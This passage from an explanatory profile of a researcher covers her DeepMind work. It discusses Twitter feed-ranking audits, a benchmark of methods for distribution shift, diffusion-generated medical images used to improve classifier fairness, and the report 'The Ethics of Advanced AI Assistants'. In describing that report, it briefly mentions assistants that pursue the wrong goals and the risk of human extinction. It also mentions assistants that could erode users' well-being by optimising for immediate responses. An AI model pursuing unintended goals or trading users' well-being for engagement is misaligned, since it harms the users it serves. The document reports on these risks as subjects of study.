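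Gauthier and colleagues mainly measured opinions rather than reach, so these figures can't confirm or correct the amplification percentages from 2020. They also recorded some participants' feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feeds and 14.6% of the time-ordered ones, but these are shares of posts, whereas Twitter's researchers had counted the people reached.

The recorded feeds also suggest why switching the ranking off had so little effect. People who moved to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their time-ordered feeds as well. By the end, these feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. An audit that compares two feeds of the same user can miss this effect, because earlier ranking has already influenced whom the user follows. Twitter's 1% group was a cleaner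 baseline because its members had never had a ranked home feed, although Twitter also suggested accounts for them to follow.

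## Google DeepMind: fairness tests on medical images and a report on AI assistants

In her autism studies, Ktena had tested classifiers on new patients from hospitals that had also supplied training data. At DeepMind she worked on the harder problem of classifying patients from hospitals that had supplied none.

### Nineteen methods and no overall winner

Engineers have many methods for making classifiers cope with a distribution shift, but earlier comparisons had cast doubt on whether any of them beat ordinary training. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six image collections. Ktena was one of the seven authors, who presented the work at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2022.

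The team made the training images differ from the test images in three ways. Suppose a classifier has to name the shape in a picture, and the test contains every combination of shape and colour equally often. Under a spurious correlation, most hearts in the training pictures are red, so the classifier may learn to look for red rather than for hearts. Under low-data drift, only a few training pictures contain anything red, and under an unseen data shift, none do. In medicine, the shape might correspond to a tumour and the colour to the hospital that took the image. They also tried adding wrong labels and using fewer training images.

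No method was best under every condition. CycleGAN, a generative model that redraws a training image in a different colour or as if it came from a different hospital, did best under spurious correlations. Pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, did best under low-data drift. It also did well on average under unseen data shifts, but other methods beat it on tissue slides from several hospitals. Randomly changing the colours was essential on two collections of simple synthetic pictures but harmful on the tissue slides. Wiles and colleagues concluded that nobody could yet pick the best method from the dataset alone.

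They had assumed that a shift changes how often each combination of features occurs, but not what an image with those features looks like. If so, a generative model that has learned what each combination looks like can supply the missing images. Ktena and Wiles built their next medical project on this idea. Its weakness is that a model can hardly learn what a combination looks like from few or no examples.

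### Making the missing images

In the 2023 preprint *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues used diffusion models to add synthetic images to a classifier's training data. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version in 2024. According to the preprint, Wiles, Sven Gowal and Pushmeet Kohli started the project. Ktena helped design the method, wrote software, ran experiments with Wiles and trained the models that enlarge the synthetic images.

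In the first of the method's three steps, the team trains a diffusion model on images with a known diagnosis and, where available, on others without one. The model receives each image with a code for the diagnosis and sometimes for the hospital or the patient's sex, with zeros where a label is missing. It can then generate images with chosen characteristics, such as an X-ray of a woman with fluid in the lungs.

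The second step is to decide which images to generate. Suppose a training set of 1,000 images has 900 of men, 95 of which show a disease, and 100 of women, 5 of which show it. The team would keep the overall disease rate at 10% but split the images with and without the disease evenly between the sexes. A synthetic set of 1,000 would contain 50 men and 50 women with the disease, and 450 of each without it.

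The synthetic set has ten times as many women with the disease as the real one. The disease is also equally common in both sexes in the synthetic set, whereas 10.6% of the men and 5% of the women in the real images had it. Equal rates make the classifier less likely to use sex as a shortcut. But if the disease is rarer in women, the classifier loses information that a doctor might want to use.

In the third step, the classifier trains on a mixture, and its training minimises

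α × average error on real images + (1 − α) × average error on synthetic images

where α is the share of real images. The team tried several values and kept the one that did best on validation data. This was a half for tissue slides, a quarter for skin images and zero for chest X-rays, so the final X-ray classifier used only synthetic images.

### Three tests on unfamiliar data

The tissue test used small patches of lymph-node slides, and the classifier had to detect breast cancer that had spread. Three hospitals supplied about 302,000 labelled training patches and 1.8 million unlabelled ones. The final test used 85,054 patches from a hospital with a different staining procedure.

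For X-rays, the team trained on 201,055 images from a public collection called CheXpert and tested on 17,723 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The classifier scored each image for five conditions. The team measured its performance by AUC, the chance that the classifier gives a random image with the condition a higher score than a random image without it.

The skin classifier sorted images into 27 conditions. It was trained on images of American patients, and its hardest test used 6,639 images from Australia, mostly of high-risk conditions. High-risk sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases, such as melanoma, that the classifier detects. The team deliberately unbalanced the training data by sex, leaving at most 100 images of the less common sex.

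The table compares the main results in the two versions. A fairness gap here is the difference in the classifier's performance between men and women.

| Result on unfamiliar data | Preprint | Journal | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue: accuracy | +7.7% | +48.5% | Absolute in the preprint, relative in the journal |
| X-rays: average AUC | +5.2% | +5.2% | Relative |
| X-rays: fairness gap | −44.6% | −44.6% | Relative; the journal also gives an absolute fall of 0.031 |
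| Skin: high-risk sensitivity | +63.5% | +63.5% | Apparently relative |
| Skin: fairness gap | 7.5 times smaller | 7.5 times smaller | Relative; the journal also gives an absolute fall of 0.044 |

The two tissue figures can't come from the same comparison. Half of the test patches were cancerous, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and a 48.5% relative gain over that is already 24 percentage points. The reason for the change is unclear. The journal version also gives the reduction in the gap between the three training hospitals as 20 percentage points in one place and 30 in another.

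The best model, which combined randomly altered colours with synthetic patches, beat a classifier trained on real patches with altered colours by only 3.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from altering the colours, which takes much less computation but had made results worse on slides from the same collection in the earlier study. Synthetic images helped more when labels were scarce. With one to ten labelled patches from each of two training hospitals, the method matched the accuracy that the basic classifier needed 1,000 to reach, though only on images from hospitals seen in training.

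The relative and absolute figures together imply that the gap between the sexes on the X-rays fell from about 0.07 to 0.04. Balancing the sexes can't explain this, because the X-ray generator used only the diagnosis. The benefit also varied widely by condition, with AUC rising by 21.1% for an enlarged heart but hardly at all for a partly collapsed lung.

The skin result is the most dramatic and needs the most care. The reduction was 7.5-fold, but the absolute figure implies that the gap fell from about 5 percentage points to less than one. The diffusion model had also trained on unlabelled images from Australia, so the test data were not entirely new to it. The sex that was scarce in training was the more common one in the Australian images, which gave the method more room to help. The preprint lists hives as a fourth high-risk condition and the journal version lists only three, yet the figures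 are the same.

Testing fairness on outside data was still the right choice. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reported that discouraging classifiers from relying on patients' demographic traits narrowed fairness gaps on familiar data but not on outside data.

Ktena and colleagues also asked three dermatologists to judge 488 synthetic skin images each. The dermatologists considered only half of the images good enough to diagnose. Their first diagnosis matched the intended condition 56% of the time, compared with 54% for other dermatologists on real images of the same conditions.

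It is less certain why the synthetic images helped. The team found that the synthetic images made the classifier's internal descriptions of images from different places 18.6% more alike than standard image changes did, and suggested that the classifier had learned more about disease and less about where an image came from. But RandAugment, a method that applies random rotations, colour changes and similar edits, made the descriptions even more alike without improving high-risk sensitivity on the Australian images, so similarity alone can't explain the gain.

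### Warnings and later results

Ktena and colleagues warned hospitals not to treat synthetic images as a substitute for collecting more real ones. A generator trained on biased data can reproduce that bias. It can also depict a disease incorrectly for one group, causing the classifier to make confident mistakes about that group. Realistic images may give non-experts too much faith in a system. The team recommended clearly labelling synthetic images in any shared database and testing every classifier on real patients' images.

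They did not claim that synthetic images protect privacy. Diffusion models can memorise and reproduce training images, and the risk is greatest for rare conditions and small groups, which the method is meant to help most.

Later work supports the use of synthetic images but suggests training on them before real images, rather than mixing the two. For *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues generated more than 565,000 chest X-rays, specifying age, sex and race as well as the medical findings. On NIH X-rays, mixing these with real images raised AUC from 0.661 to 0.696, while training in sequence raised it to 0.726. Across all their datasets, training in sequence also cut the gap between groups in missed diagnoses by 19.3%. Training on synthetic images alone did slightly worse than training on real ones when tested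 on familiar data, so the all-synthetic classifier that worked best for Ktena's team may not be a good general approach.

In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) found that adding 40,000 synthetic CT slices to only 500 real ones made a COVID-19 classifier worse. Mixing in synthetic slices began to help at around 20,000 real ones. Ktena's team adjusted the share of synthetic images for each task, which would have given them some protection against this problem.

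Training in sequence did much better here too. Ibrahim and colleagues trained a classifier on synthetic slices and then on 585 real ones. On their scale, 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier reached 0.52 for the lowest-scoring group, compared with 0.17 for one trained on all 58,499 real slices. But the generator had learned from another 62,829 labelled slices, so the method saved much less data than it first appears. Those slices also appear to have been used as the test set, which would inflate the score.

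The quality of the generator also matters. In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026), classifiers trained on images from a newer model mislabelled 40% of diseased X-rays as healthy, which is still a high rate but lower than the 46% for classifiers trained on images from Moroianu's model.

### The report on AI assistants

Ktena's other major publication of 2024, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), examines the likely effects of AI agents that plan and carry out actions for people who instruct them in ordinary language. The report, which contains no experiments, covers safety, misuse, manipulation, privacy and inequality, among other topics. Its central argument is that an assistant should respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society, and not simply do what its user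 asks.

Ktena is listed eighth among the report's 57 authors, and second, after Nenad Tomašev, among the eight who wrote its chapter on well-being. Five other people wrote the chapter on safety, which discusses assistants that pursue the wrong goals and the possibility of human extinction.

The well-being chapter is about how to build an assistant that is good for its user. Tomašev, Ktena and their co-authors held that assistants should not harm users' well-being, but took no position on whether assistants should also improve it.

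They began with three philosophical theories of well-being. Hedonists equate it with the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists equate it with getting what one wants, or would want if fully informed. Objective list theorists think some things, such as knowledge and close relationships, are good for people whether they want them or not.

The choice of theory affects what an assistant should do. If a user asks for one more episode at two in the morning, an assistant built to satisfy immediate desires plays it. One built around informed desires might suggest sleep, but it would have to guess what the user would want after thinking it over. One that followed an objective list that included health would also favour sleep, but somebody would have to write the list and decide when it overrides the user's request.

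Developers of any of these assistants would also need a way to measure well-being. Nobody can observe it directly, so they have to rely on proxies, and the easiest to collect are often poor. Income is simple to record but often doesn't lead to satisfaction with life. Even health can mislead. In one study that the chapter cites, illness explained only 20% of the variation in reported well-being among people near the end of life. Most existing measures also rest on correlations, so a company that acts on them may change the proxy without making the user better off.

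Recommender systems tend to optimise for what people respond to in the moment, as Twitter's ranked feed did. An assistant that learns from its user's behaviour could cause the same problem in many more areas of life, and companies may have a commercial reason to allow it.

People also adapt to the technology they use, which can hide a problem. In another study from the chapter, people who used a deliberately worsened search engine found what they wanted as often as those who used the normal one, because they had changed how they searched. A company that measured only success would have missed the difference. Similarly, a user might seem content with an assistant after lowering their expectations or adopting preferences it had encouraged.

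The chapter ends with six recommendations for developers: involve experts and affected communities, be open about which idea of well-being they are using, choose proxies based on good evidence, separate long-term preferences from immediate ones, collect data ethically, and monitor the effects after release. These are sensible, but they don't solve the hardest problem, which is how to balance short-term wishes against long-term well-being. Tomašev, Ktena and their co-authors called this one of the most important open questions in the design of assistants.

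The recommendations are also voluntary. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) criticises research on aligning assistants for focusing on how the AI treats the user and neglecting the developer, who chooses every feature and can change it later. It proposes a remedy that draws on fiduciary duty, the obligation of someone such as a trustee to put another person's interests first.

This criticism is of the field in general, and Gabriel and colleagues had partly anticipated it by treating the developer as a party with its own interests. In 2025, two of the report's lead authors, Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, went further by describing alignment as a set of relationships between each pair of four parties, namely the AI system, the user, the developer and society. The 2026 paper builds on their account. The objection still applies to the well-being chapter, which recommends that developers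 choose good measures but doesn't address what should happen when those measures conflict with profit.

### Solvers, privacy, causes and Gemini

Ktena's remaining DeepMind papers covered very different subjects. After the 2020 paper on mixed integer programs, she worked with some of the same colleagues on *Learning a Large Neighborhood Search Algorithm for Mixed Integer Programs* (2021). A large neighborhood search starts from a complete solution and improves it by repeatedly letting the solver change some variables while the rest stay fixed.

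*Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images* (2023) addressed the privacy problem that her medical study left open. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much any one training image can affect the finished model, which makes it harder to recover a patient's image from the model.

*Constrained Causal Bayesian Optimization* (2023) is about finding the action that most improves one outcome while keeping others within set limits. A doctor faces this kind of problem when choosing a dose that lowers blood pressure without damaging the kidneys. With *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024), she moved from single-task classifiers to adapting a general-purpose model for medicine, which is closer to her current work at EIT.
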